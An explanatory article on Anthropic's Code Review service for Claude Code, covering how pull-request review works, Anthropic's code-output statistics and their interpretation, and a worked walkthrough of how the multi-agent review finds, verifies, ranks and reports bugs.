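# Anthropic's Code Review for Claude Code

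## What did Anthropic release in March 2026, and what is code review?

Code Review is a service that looks for bugs in software before they reach users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, released it on March 9, 2026. When a developer proposes a change to a program, several Claude agents examine it for errors and security gaps. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as file search. A further check discards false alarms, and the service posts the remaining problems as comments beside the relevant lines of code.

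The March version was a research preview, an early version that customers use while the company is still adjusting it. It was available only to organizations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, and only for code on GitHub, a platform where software teams store their code and discuss changes to it. An administrator switched the service on, installed Anthropic's GitHub app and chose which repositories (the stores of a project's files and their history) to cover. The service then reviewed new proposed changes without any setup by individual developers. It could comment on a change but not approve it. A review took about 20 minutes on average and generally cost $15 to $25.

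*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the service, attributes the release to a shortage of reviewers' time. Code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year, and review had become a bottleneck. Customers also said that their developers were stretched and skimmed many changes that needed a proper read. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds Code Review to Claude Code for enterprises*, Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product, told TechCrunch that the company's own programming tool, Claude Code, had added to the backlog by increasing the amount of code that people needed to review.

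Developers' reactions were mostly positive, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*, though some doubted that teams making many changes a day would tolerate the price and the wait. Nir Zabari, an AI researcher, complained that Anthropic had not explained what each agent focuses on.

The service also raises confidentiality concerns because it has to read a customer's source code on Anthropic's machines. VentureBeat's *Anthropic rolls out Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a company spokesperson who said that Anthropic does not train models on customers' data, but gave no details of how long it keeps the code. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the preview, the service was not open to organizations with Zero Data Retention, under which Anthropic does not keep what a customer sends to its models.

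### How a change gets into a program

Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders over $50, and the owners decide to include orders of exactly $50. The developer changes one symbol in one line, from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to".

She makes the change in her own copy of the codebase, which is all of the program's source code. She tries it out, sees free delivery on a $50 basket, and uploads her version to GitHub. To get her change into the main codebase, from which the company builds the shop that customers use, she opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that an author submits for checking before it is added. It is called a pull request because she is asking the people who maintain the main codebase to pull her changes in.

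The most important part of the PR's page on GitHub is the diff, which shows the lines that the PR adds, removes or alters. Here it contains the old line, the new line and a few unchanged lines on either side for context. The page doesn't include the rest of the codebase, which may be hundreds of thousands of lines long, though a reader can search it separately.

Opening the PR also starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on each pull request. A build turns the source code into a working program and fails if its parts are incompatible. Within minutes, the page shows a green or red mark for each check. On the team that develops Claude Code, a red mark on a required check blocks the change from proceeding (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

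Then a colleague reads the diff and either approves it or comments on particular lines. This check by someone other than the author is code review in the ordinary sense. The author answers the comments and uploads a correction, CI runs again, and the colleague takes another look. If someone else has changed the same line in the meantime, the author must also resolve a conflict, because the software can't determine automatically which version to keep. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists CI failures, review comments and conflicts as the usual follow-up to a PR. These jobs are tiny, but they interrupt whatever the developer has started since.

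After the approval, someone merges the PR, adding its changes to the main codebase, and the new delivery rule reaches customers with the next release. If orders start to go wrong, the team can revert the PR, which undoes those changes. Reverting works well for a fault that shows up at once, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault, and it doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out by mistake.

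### What review is for

Wang gives code review two jobs: finding and fixing problems before they ship, and building a shared understanding of the code across the team.

Code review also gives a team a shared understanding of its code, a benefit that is easy to overlook. The colleague who approves the delivery change knows that the rule has moved to $50 and which file contains it, so they can deal with a customer's complaint while the author is on holiday. New members also learn many of the team's preferences from the comments on their first few PRs. A service such as Code Review can explain a bug to the author, but a colleague who stops reading diffs because Claude reads them won't learn about the code that way.

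How much that matters depends on the team. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said nobody keeps a complete mental model of that codebase. Probably nobody has ever had one for a large program, but teams have usually been able to count on at least one person knowing each part well, and reviewing other people's changes is one way people get to know a part.

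Automated tools already catch many defects before a colleague looks at the code. A linter scans source code, without running it, for known bad patterns such as an unused variable or a line that breaks the team's formatting rules. A type checker makes sure that kinds of data match, so that the code does not multiply a price by a customer's name. Tests run parts of the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The shop might have one test that checks that a $60 basket gets free delivery, and another that checks that a $40 basket is charged a fee.

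Both of those tests pass with the old symbol and the new one, because neither checks a basket of exactly $50. A passing CI run is therefore very little evidence that this change is correct.

Suppose the refund code, in a different file, contains its own copy of the old rule. A customer orders goods for exactly $50, gets free delivery, returns the goods, and receives a refund for a delivery fee she never paid. The linter and type checker report nothing, because every line is well formed and every price is still a number. The tests pass unless someone has written one that takes a $50 order through both purchase and return. The colleague may well miss the problem too, because the refund code is not in the diff. To find it, a reviewer has to look for other places where the program applies the delivery rule.

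Bugs caused by timing also get past automatic checks. A sample report in Anthropic's documentation describes an app that renews a user's login just as the user logs out, which leaves the old session open. Renewal and logout each work on their own, and an ordinary test runs them one after the other, so it misses a fault that appears only when they overlap.

By default, Code Review looks for errors like these, which would break a program in live use, and ignores formatting and missing tests. Anthropic also suggests that customers tell it to skip whatever their CI already enforces, so that its comments don't repeat what a linter has reported. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of developers named AI solutions that were "almost right" as their biggest frustration, according to TechInformed. Such code will generally pass a linter, so a reviewer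 that concentrates on bugs suits code written by a language model.

### Claude Code and the older GitHub Action

Anthropic added the service to Claude Code, its programming agent. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, such as free delivery on orders of exactly $50, and Claude Code finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests. It can also open the PR. People use it in a terminal or through desktop, web and mobile apps. Anthropic confirmed to VentureBeat that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year by February 12, 2026, so it produces many PRs.

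Anthropic already offered a way to have Claude review PRs, an add-on called the Claude Code GitHub Action. GitHub Actions is GitHub's system for running automatic jobs when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening a PR, and many teams use it for their CI. The add-on is open source and runs Claude as one of those jobs, inside the customer's own CI, on a workflow that the customer sets up and maintains. It can also handle tasks unrelated to review.

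Code Review, by contrast, runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and follows a procedure Anthropic designed. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then tests each suspected bug against the code before the service reports it. The service assigns more agents to large or complicated PRs and gives trivial ones a lighter pass. Customers can add their own instructions but do not have to build anything.

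Anthropic described the new service as more thorough and more expensive than the Action, which it kept available. The design makes the claim of greater thoroughness plausible, but the announcement included no trial of the two on the same PRs. Customers on other plans can run a command in Claude Code that reviews a diff on the developer's own machine. The command needs no GitHub app and works before a PR exists.

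### Two bugs from the announcement

Anthropic illustrated the launch with two examples of bugs that Code Review had caught. In one, an Anthropic engineer changed a single line in a production service, a program in live use. The change looked routine, and changes of that kind normally get a quick approval, but Code Review flagged it as critical. It would have broken the service's authentication, the step that establishes who is making a request before the service responds. The engineer fixed the problem before the merge and said afterwards that they would not have caught it on their own.

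Anthropic did not publish the line, so outsiders cannot judge how well hidden the fault was. The company said it was easy to read past in the diff but obvious once pointed out, which suggests that inattention was at least part of the problem. A one-line diff is easy to approve after a glance. It also doesn't show the code elsewhere in the service that depends on the line. For example, suppose the line sets the name that the login code uses to look up a key. The new name may look sensible, but if the key is still stored under the old name, every login will fail, and a reviewer who reads only the diff cannot know that.

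The other bug was at TrueNAS, which makes an operating system for storage servers and had early access to Code Review. Its developers were refactoring the code that handles encryption in ZFS, the file system that holds the data. Refactoring means reorganizing code without intending to change what it does. The code was part of the TrueNAS middleware, the layer between the administrator's screens and the storage system. In adjacent code, Code Review reported a type mismatch that was wiping the cache of encryption keys on every sync without an error message.

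The cache stores keys that the system uses to unlock encrypted data. A type mismatch occurs when code treats one kind of data as another. In many programming languages, for example, the number 7 and the text "7" are not equal. Suppose a routine is meant to keep every key whose label appears on a list. If the labels are numbers and the list holds text, the routine will find no matches and discard all the keys. Anthropic did not describe the TrueNAS fault in that much detail, but a mistake of this type would have the same effect.

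Even a careful reader of the diff would have had little chance of catching this bug, because it was older than the PR. Someone checking only whether the new lines are correct has no reason to study the old ones beside them. The bug also raised no error, so it would not have failed a CI check unless a test looked in the cache after a sync. Code Review has a separate label, "Pre-existing", for bugs that were in the codebase before the PR.

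VentureBeat reasonably counted both among the kinds of bug that human reviewers are most likely to miss, though it cited no figures. Anthropic picked the examples, and two successes don't show how often the service finds or misses such bugs.

林 (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍* that the research preview that began on March 9 lasted until October 15, 2026, when Anthropic made Code Review generally available to Team and Enterprise customers. On November 23, the company released a beta of Claude Ship. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), it combines Code Review with an agent that fixes PRs and another that can approve them where a team's policy allows.

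## What does a 200% rise in code output per engineer mean?

Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% "in the last year," which means it tripled, for example from 100 units of code per engineer to 300. Because the figure is per engineer, hiring alone can't account for the growth.

Anthropic did not define "code output". It might mean lines of code, PRs or something else, and which one it means matters to reviewers. An engineer who used to open one 100-line PR a day could triple her lines by opening one 300-line PR. She could also triple her PRs by opening three 30-line PRs, while writing slightly less code than before.

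The best clue to the unit comes from interviews with Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. *Boris Cherny* (2026), a podcast summary dated February 19, puts the rise in productivity per engineer at 200% since Claude Code launched. The launch was in February 2025, so this period nearly matches "the last year" in the announcement. WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), a recap of a later interview, gives the unit as merges per engineer per day. It adds that the engineering organization had doubled since adopting Claude Code. If there were twice as many engineers and each merged three times as often, total merges would be six times as high.

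"Code output" therefore most likely means merges, but the evidence is weak. The recap by WorkOS, a software company that presented the interview event, doesn't make clear whether the unit came from Cherny or the recap's writer.

### Anthropic's other measures

Anthropic has published several other figures for its code output, with different units and starting points. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reported a 67% rise in merged PRs per engineer per day when the company's engineering organization adopted Claude Code. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* (January 2026) repeated the number and called PRs an "incomplete measure" of developers' speed but a close proxy for what teams care about.

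Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that help develop their successors, includes a chart of the code merged per person in each quarter since 2021. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used that chart in a July note and gave values for the last three quarters. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, describes how the company replaced the system that stores its code and gives daily totals for its main repository.

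| Period | What Anthropic counted | Size of change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published December 2025 | PRs merged per engineer per day | 1.67 times | Before engineering adopted Claude Code |
| Year to March 2026 | "Code output" per engineer | 3 times | A year earlier |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Lines merged per contributor | 2.5 times | 2021–2024 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per contributor | 5.8 times | 2021–2024 |
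| Second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per contributor | 8 times | 2021–2024 |
| May to September 2026 | Changes merged per day, main repository | 2,500 to over 30,000 | May 2026 |

Reports differ on the baseline for the eightfold figure. Fortune (2026) gave it as the period before 2025 in a June 5 article, but a second Fortune (2026) article six days later gave it as 2021–2025. The discrepancy comes from Anthropic's own essay, which gives "2021-2025" in the introduction and 2024 in the main text. The essay states that lines per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so baselines of 2024 and 2021–2024 are equivalent. Including 2025, when output was already rising, would raise the baseline and reduce the multiple. If output in every quarter of 2025 was at most 2.5 times the 2024 level, as it was in the last quarter, the rise would still be at least sixfold.

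The average also may not reflect what most engineers produce. Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the number is a mean, calculated by dividing total code by total contributors. A few very heavy users can pull a mean well above what most people do. For example, Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code* says Cherny reported shipping 22 PRs on one day and 27 on another.

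### Which figures fit together

The 67% and 200% increases are compatible if both count merges. Merges per engineer would then have risen from 1.67 to 3 times the old level, a further increase of about 80%, between the first measurement and early 2026. That is fast, but the line count more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

The 200% rise could also refer to lines of code. It would mean a tripling, which falls between the 2.5 times the baseline that engineers merged in late 2025 and the 5.8 times they merged in early 2026. Cherny was already using the figure in February, so it may rest on data from around the turn of the year. It doesn't fit the first quarter of 2026 as a whole, because 5.8 would be a tripling only if engineers had been merging nearly twice the baseline by early 2025, before most of them had Claude Code.

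The 200% figure was probably out of date by June. WorkOS reported the same number that Cherny had given in February, although the line count had kept rising in between.

The totals for the main repository are harder to relate to the other figures because they cover the whole company, and Anthropic did not publish the number of engineers behind them. The comparison also sets an average against what looks like a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) about Anthropic's article of the same name, describes the article's chart as showing around 1,000 merges per weekday in January, about 3,000 in late May and about 17,000 in early September. The highest single day was September 9, with 30,401. The rise from a May average of 2,500 to an ordinary early-September weekday of 17,000 is roughly sevenfold, compared with twelvefold for the headline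 numbers.

The unit being counted also changed. In late May Anthropic began moving from GitHub PRs to change requests in Antique, a review tool it had built, and the move was almost complete by mid-July. If Antique encourages people or agents to submit work in smaller pieces, some of the growth comes from dividing the same work into more requests. Growth was slower in Claude Code's own codebase, which is outside the main repository. Wang reports that merged PRs there more than doubled from June to September.

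All these series rise steeply, so Anthropic's engineers almost certainly merge far more code than they did in 2024. But no single multiple describes the increase, and the 200% figure comes from one point in time, when output was still rising.

### Why three times the code is not three times the value

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to change the free-delivery rule. A person might edit one symbol, while an agent might write a new function, a settings file and a page of comments, but the shop would charge its customers the same either way. Counting lines would make the agent look many times more productive. Anthropic accepts that output can rise more than productivity. *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

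Some of the extra code does new things that nobody would have paid a person to do. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, it found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards and other nice-to-have tools. Such work isn't always trivial. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years.

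Quality is another reason for caution. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. They therefore rated it lower for most of the year covered by the 200% claim. Worse code takes more time later to repair or understand.

Engineers also spend much of their time deciding what to build, talking to users, planning experiments and reading each other's changes. If none of that gets faster, tripling their code output can't triple what they get done overall.

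Employees' estimates of their productivity gains are lower than the measured increases in code output. In the August 2025 survey, they put their gain at 50%, compared with a 67% rise in merged PRs. In March 2026, when lines per contributor were nearly six times the baseline, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

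### Kwa's estimate

Kwa tried to work out how much more a researcher at Anthropic gets done, given that each one merges eight times as much code. To simplify, he assumed that new code is as good and as concise as old code, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

He then borrows a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which describes how two inputs combine into one output. Here the inputs are code and everything else a researcher does:

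research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Each exponent is the share of time its activity took before AI. If other work stays the same and code rises eightfold, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The formula assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other work, so Kwa tests alternatives with a more general version. Suppose first that the two are poor substitutes, because more code is of little use without more thinking about what to run. Researchers would then cut their coding time from 50% of the week to about 17% and spend the hours saved on other work. To merge eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and research output rises 2.75 times. Now suppose that code replaces other work easily. Researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, so they would only need to code 4.8 times as fast to merge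 eight times as much, and research output rises 2.91 times. Kwa shows that the two results are similar partly by luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to the assumption when code output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to 8.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa accounts for that difference, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

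Correcting the assumption about verbosity lowers the estimate more. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, the eightfold rise in code falls to 4.4 times after adjusting for verbosity, and the gain in research output falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, so the later rise to 8 times must mostly have another cause.

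He also considers barely useful code, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand, and the possibility that researchers write more code because it has become fun. Allowing for all this, his central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, whose comment Kwa prints, finds a doubling plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's basic formula would then give about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that the group of contributors stayed comparable over the years.

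The share of time spent coding matters just as much. Kwa assumed half because most people he asked found that reasonable, but he says he is quite unsure of it. If the share is one third, the formula gives exactly 2, even without adjusting for verbosity. I'd put less weight on the 2.5 than on his broader result that researchers are getting considerably more done, but much less than eight times as much.

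The same formula gives a rough estimate for the March claim. If real code output per engineer tripled and coding was half the job, total output rose by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7. If the 200% counts merges, this estimate holds only if the average merge contains as much useful work as before.

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed that AI fell well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. Kwa sees no contradiction, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one proposed weighting, a researcher gain of 2.83 times speeds up overall progress by 1.77 times.

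### Studies outside Anthropic

Independent studies mostly find smaller gains, though many of them used older tools. The most careful evidence comes from trials in which METR randomly decided, task by task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect (METR, 2026).

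METR considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and the tasks that AI helps most.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, the same multiple as in Anthropic's claim. The median answer for how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks that it makes quick but that were never very important. These are self-reports from volunteers, and developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

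Records of actual work show a similar gap. According to Futurum Group, a study published in *Science* in January 2026 analyzed more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers. AI wrote 29% of US developers' Python functions, but productivity rose by just 3.6%, and only among experienced developers. The data predate the models of 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to Anthropic's recent output, but it does show that productivity can rise only slightly even when AI writes a large share of the code.

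Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives figures from the company's own monitoring of software teams. Developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more PRs, while their organizations' delivery measures stayed flat. Faros AI has an interest in the problem because it sells tools for measuring it. But the figures are still useful because they imply that PRs per task rose by more than 60%, which means merge counts can overstate the increase in completed tasks.

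Google's DORA program, which studies how teams deliver software, also looked at what happens after code is merged. *DORA 2025* found that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability (Harvey, 2025). daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarizes data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic builds and tests. Average activity rose 59% in a year, but nearly all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams.

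Some companies have seen growth closer to Anthropic's early figures. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Fin's *2×* reports that the software company doubled its merged PRs per research and development employee in nine months, and acknowledges that the measure is easy to criticize.

### What it does to reviewers

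Anthropic's argument that review had become a bottleneck depends on the volume of code engineers produce. Doubts about the value of that code do little to weaken the argument, because a reviewer has to read a change before knowing whether it was worth writing.

A team that opens 100 PRs a week and spends 30 minutes reviewing each needs 50 hours for review. If it can spare 60 hours, its reviewers are at 83% of capacity and can keep up. If the number of PRs triples, the work rises to 150 hours, or 250% of capacity. The reviewers can either read 120 PRs properly and leave 180 waiting, with the queue growing every week, or give each PR 12 minutes instead of 30. The second option is the skimming that Anthropic's customers described. Anthropic's own reviewers may have been skimming too, as only 16% of its PRs received substantive comments before it introduced the automated reviewer.

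This calculation assumes that the number of PRs grows in step with code output. If the 200% refers to merged PRs, that is roughly true by definition. If it refers to lines, the team might still open 100 PRs, each three times as long, and the load would be about the same if reading time grows with length. Smaller PRs would help, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that agents' PRs change fewer lines on average than people's. But even if each review took 15 minutes, 300 PRs would need 75 hours, which is still more than the team has. At 30 minutes per review, Anthropic's older figure of 67% more PRs would give a load of 139%.

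The 60 hours could also increase, because engineers who no longer type most of their code have time to review more of it. In a team of ten, 150 hours is 15 hours each per week, up from 5, which is possible but would use up much of the time AI had saved. Hiring doesn't solve the problem if the new engineers produce PRs at the same rate, because the review work then grows as fast as the number of reviewers.

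Anthropic describes this with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If a change takes four hours to write and half an hour to review, review is 11% of the total. If the writing becomes eight times as fast, the total falls from four and a half hours to one, and review is half of it. Faster writing alone can never bring the total below half an hour.

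At Anthropic's later volumes, no plausible amount of extra reviewing time would be enough. On a weekday in early September, about 17,000 changes merged into the main repository. Spending half an hour of human review on each would have taken 8,500 hours, a full day's work for more than a thousand people.

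## How does a review run, from opened pull request to posted comment?

Code Review does much of this reading. Anthropic has published the order of the steps in a review and the format of the results, but not the list of agents, their instructions or the exact test a suspected bug must pass.

An invented PR can show what happens at each step. The online shop takes card payments through an outside payment provider. Sometimes the provider doesn't answer within ten seconds, and the customer gets an error message. A developer writes a function that makes up to three attempts:

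```python
def pay(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return charge(order.card, order.total)
        except Timeout:
            log("No answer from the provider, trying again")
    raise PaymentFailed(order)
```

In the same PR she adds a line to a weekly staff report, showing what share of payments needed a retry. The tests pass.

The new function can charge a customer twice. The provider may have taken the money even when no answer arrives, because its reply can get lost. Providers guard against this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to each payment. If two requests carry the same key, the provider takes the money only once. But the shop's `charge` function, in a file that the PR doesn't touch, creates a new key every time it runs, so the provider treats the second attempt as a new payment.

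### What starts a review

According to Anthropic's documentation, an owner of the company's Claude account chooses one of three review settings for each repository. Under "Once after PR creation", Claude reviews a pull request (PR) when the author opens it or marks a draft as ready. Under "After every push", Claude also reviews the PR each time the author pushes (uploads) new changes. Under "Manual", Claude doesn't review a PR until someone writes `@claude review` in a comment.

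That comment works under all three settings and on draft PRs, which automatic reviews skip. The commenter needs permission to change the repository. The comment starts a single review, while `@claude review always` also triggers another after each later push. Until July 2026 the shorter command did this too, so someone who wanted one review could end up paying for several.

People who contribute to an open-source project usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository. Claude never reviews a PR from a fork automatically, whatever the setting. Someone with write access to the original repository has to request each review, so strangers can't run up the project's bill by opening PRs.

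If a team has chosen "After every push", the review starts when a developer opens a pull request. Within a few minutes, an entry named Claude Code Review appears beside the CI results.

### The search

The agents work in parallel. Anthropic says they look for problems including logic errors, security vulnerabilities, broken edge cases (unusual but possible situations) and regressions (things that worked until the change broke them). It doesn't say whether each type of problem has its own agent. 林 reports that a review has four stages, which probably correspond to the four jobs in Anthropic's documentation: finding, verifying, ranking and reporting problems.

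In the shop's PR, an agent looking for logic errors follows the call from `pay` to `charge`, finds the new key and reports that a retry can charge twice. An agent looking for edge cases checks what happens when a reply gets lost, finds the same bug and reports it at the line in `charge` that creates the key. It also finds that the staff report divides the number of retries by the number of payments, which will crash the report in a week with no payments.

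Other agents report three more problems. The `pay` function looks as if it will crash when a customer has no card on file. The `refund` function, which was already there just below `pay`, shows the customer a success message even when the provider has refused the refund. The new log message leaves out the order number, which the shop's written rules require.

The agents have now made six reports about five problems, and the one about the missing card is a false alarm.

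### Verification

A verifier can test the report of a double charge by tracing the sequence. The first request reaches the provider, which takes the money. The reply gets lost, the ten-second timeout expires and the loop starts again. `charge` creates a new key, and the provider takes the money a second time. Nothing in the code prevents this, so the verifier keeps the finding.

To check the report about the missing card, the verifier looks up every place that calls `pay`. The only one is the checkout page, which rejects orders without a card before calling `pay`. The crash can't happen, so the service drops the report and the developer never sees it. The suspicion was reasonable for anyone who had read only the new function. If Claude had posted it, the developer would have had to read the checkout code to find out that it was wrong.

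In October 2026 Wang gave more detail on how the Claude Code team itself runs this step. Several verifiers vote on each finding, and only the findings that pass are ranked. Customers probably get something similar, since Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all its PRs, but the company hasn't published the number of verifiers or the majority required. If there were three and two had to agree, the double charge might pass by three votes to none. The staff report might pass by only two to one, because one verifier could vote against it on the grounds that the shop takes payments every week.

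Voting can also reject a real bug if most of the verifiers fail to see how it could happen. A bug that no agent suspects never reaches a vote. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) describes a real case much like the invented one. Claude passed a change that counted a refund twice after a timeout at the payment company Stripe, and two other AI systems, Codex and Grok, each found the bug independently. The evidence is rough because paddo ran Claude at medium effort and some of the bugs in the log may have entered the code between the two reviews.

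Anthropic doesn't specify whether the verifiers run the code or only read it. Its advice on customizing reviews suggests that they sometimes rely on weak evidence. A team can require every claim about behavior to cite a file and line "in the source, not an inference from naming", which Anthropic says reduces false positives. The rule wouldn't help if the default check already caught every guess based on a name, such as the assumption that a function called `charge_once` charges only once.

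### Duplicates and severity

Next, the service merges reports of the same problem. The two reports of the double charge point to different files, but one fix resolves both, so they become one finding. Four findings remain, and each gets one of three labels.

| Severity | Meaning | In the shop's PR |
|---|---|---|
| Important | A bug that the author should fix before merging | A retry can charge twice; the staff report crashes in a week without payments |
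| Nit | A minor issue that needn't delay the merge | The log message has no order number |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was in the codebase before this PR | `refund` shows success after a refusal |

Important and Nit describe how serious a problem is, while Pre-existing describes where it came from, so a Pre-existing bug can be the most serious one in a review. The double charge hasn't reached any customers yet, but the refund bug may be misleading them today, and a team that reads only the Important findings will miss it. Looking for old bugs also takes effort away from reviewing the new code. According to InfoQ, Anthropic described one of its own reviews in which the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

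None of the shop's tests simulates a lost reply, but Code Review doesn't label this gap in the PR. It comments on missing tests and formatting only if a team asks it to.

### What the developer sees

Claude posts each finding as a comment beside the relevant line. Each comment gives the problem, its trigger and the fix in a few sentences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the product page for the wider set of tools. The comment on the double charge might read: "If the provider takes the payment but its reply gets lost, this loop sends the payment again with a new key, and the customer pays twice. Create the key once, before the loop, and pass it to `charge`." The reader can open a section below that to see why Claude flagged the code and how it verified the problem.

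Claude also summarizes the findings at the top of the review, and the entry beside the CI results has a details page that lists every finding by severity. GitHub's view of the changed files marks the affected lines in red, yellow or gray. If the developer pushes a correction during a review, a line Claude is commenting on may move or disappear, and GitHub may reject the comment. The finding still appears on the details page. When Claude finds nothing, the entry records that, and Claude may add a short comment to confirm it.

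The developer creates the key before the loop and pushes the fix. Because the shop reviews every push, a new review starts, and Claude closes the comment thread if the bug is gone. Replying in the thread doesn't prompt Claude to answer or change anything. If she thinks a finding is wrong, she can mark its thread as resolved herself.

The second review might find a subtler bug. After three lost replies, `pay` reports that the payment failed, although the provider may have taken the money on the first attempt. Fixing this will start a third review. One PR on the Claude Code team went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and according to paddo the team's reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change.

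### Why a review never blocks a merge

On GitHub, a required check blocks a merge if it fails, but not if it ends as "neutral". Code Review's check always ends as neutral, whether the review found nothing, found ten Important bugs or failed partway through. The shop's developer could therefore merge the double-charge bug while Claude's comment about it is still unresolved.

Anthropic says it chose this so that teams could keep their existing review process. The choice also means that a false positive can't hold up an urgent fix, and a fault on Anthropic's side can't stop customers from releasing software.

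A team that wants a stricter rule can add one. The last line of the details page contains the number of findings of each severity, in a form that another program can read. For the first review of the shop's PR it would be:

```json
{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 1}
```

Here "normal" means Important. Anthropic's help article *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* also uses "normal", so customers may see both terms for the same severity. The shop could write a CI job that reads this line and fails if the first number is above zero, then require that job to pass. The Claude Code team similarly blocks merges in its own repository while findings from the code review or a separate security review are open.

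Such a job has to allow for unfinished reviews. A review that times out also ends as neutral and may have no numbers. If the job treats a missing number as zero, it will pass an unreviewed PR. The same can happen once the company reaches its monthly spending limit, because the service then skips the review and leaves a comment explaining why. It's safer for the job to fail when the numbers are missing, but then the team can't merge while Code Review is unavailable. The service retries some interrupted reviews automatically, and anyone with write access can request a new one.

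### Project rules in CLAUDE.md

Teams steer the reviewer with two text files in the repository. The first, CLAUDE.md, holds general instructions that Claude Code reads for every task, such as how to run the tests or what a log message must contain. Code Review reads it as background and reports new violations as Nits, as it did with the missing order number. If a PR makes a statement in CLAUDE.md out of date, Claude also points out that the file needs a correction. A large project can have a CLAUDE.md in each folder, with rules that apply only there.

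Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course page, recommends adding a rule to CLAUDE.md when a review flags the same mistake a second time. Claude Code also reads the file when it writes code, so the rule may prevent the mistake rather than just catch it. But each rule makes the file longer, and every line loads into every session. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* warns that a long file makes Claude less likely to follow the instructions that matter, and suggests a limit of 200 lines.

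### Review rules in REVIEW.md

The second file, REVIEW.md, applies only to reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic described it as the highest-priority instruction for every agent, overriding the service's default guidance. According to later documentation, the agents that find and verify bugs receive the file alongside the default guidance, and the agents that rank and report bugs consult it before they assign severities and write the review. Anthropic no longer promises that a team's rules will always override the defaults, but it still presents REVIEW.md as the place to redefine severities, exclude folders and add checks.

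The shop might write this one:

```markdown
# Review rules for the shop

- Important means that a customer could lose money or an order,
  or see another customer's data.
- Post nothing about files in reports/. Only our own staff use them.
- Changes to payment code need a test in which the provider's
  reply never arrives. Report a missing one as Important.
- After the first review of a PR, post no new Nits.
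```

If the agents follow these rules, the first review of the payment PR changes as follows.

| Problem | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| A retry can charge twice | Important | Important |
| No test for a lost reply | Not reported | Important |
| Staff report crashes in a week without payments | Important | Not reported |
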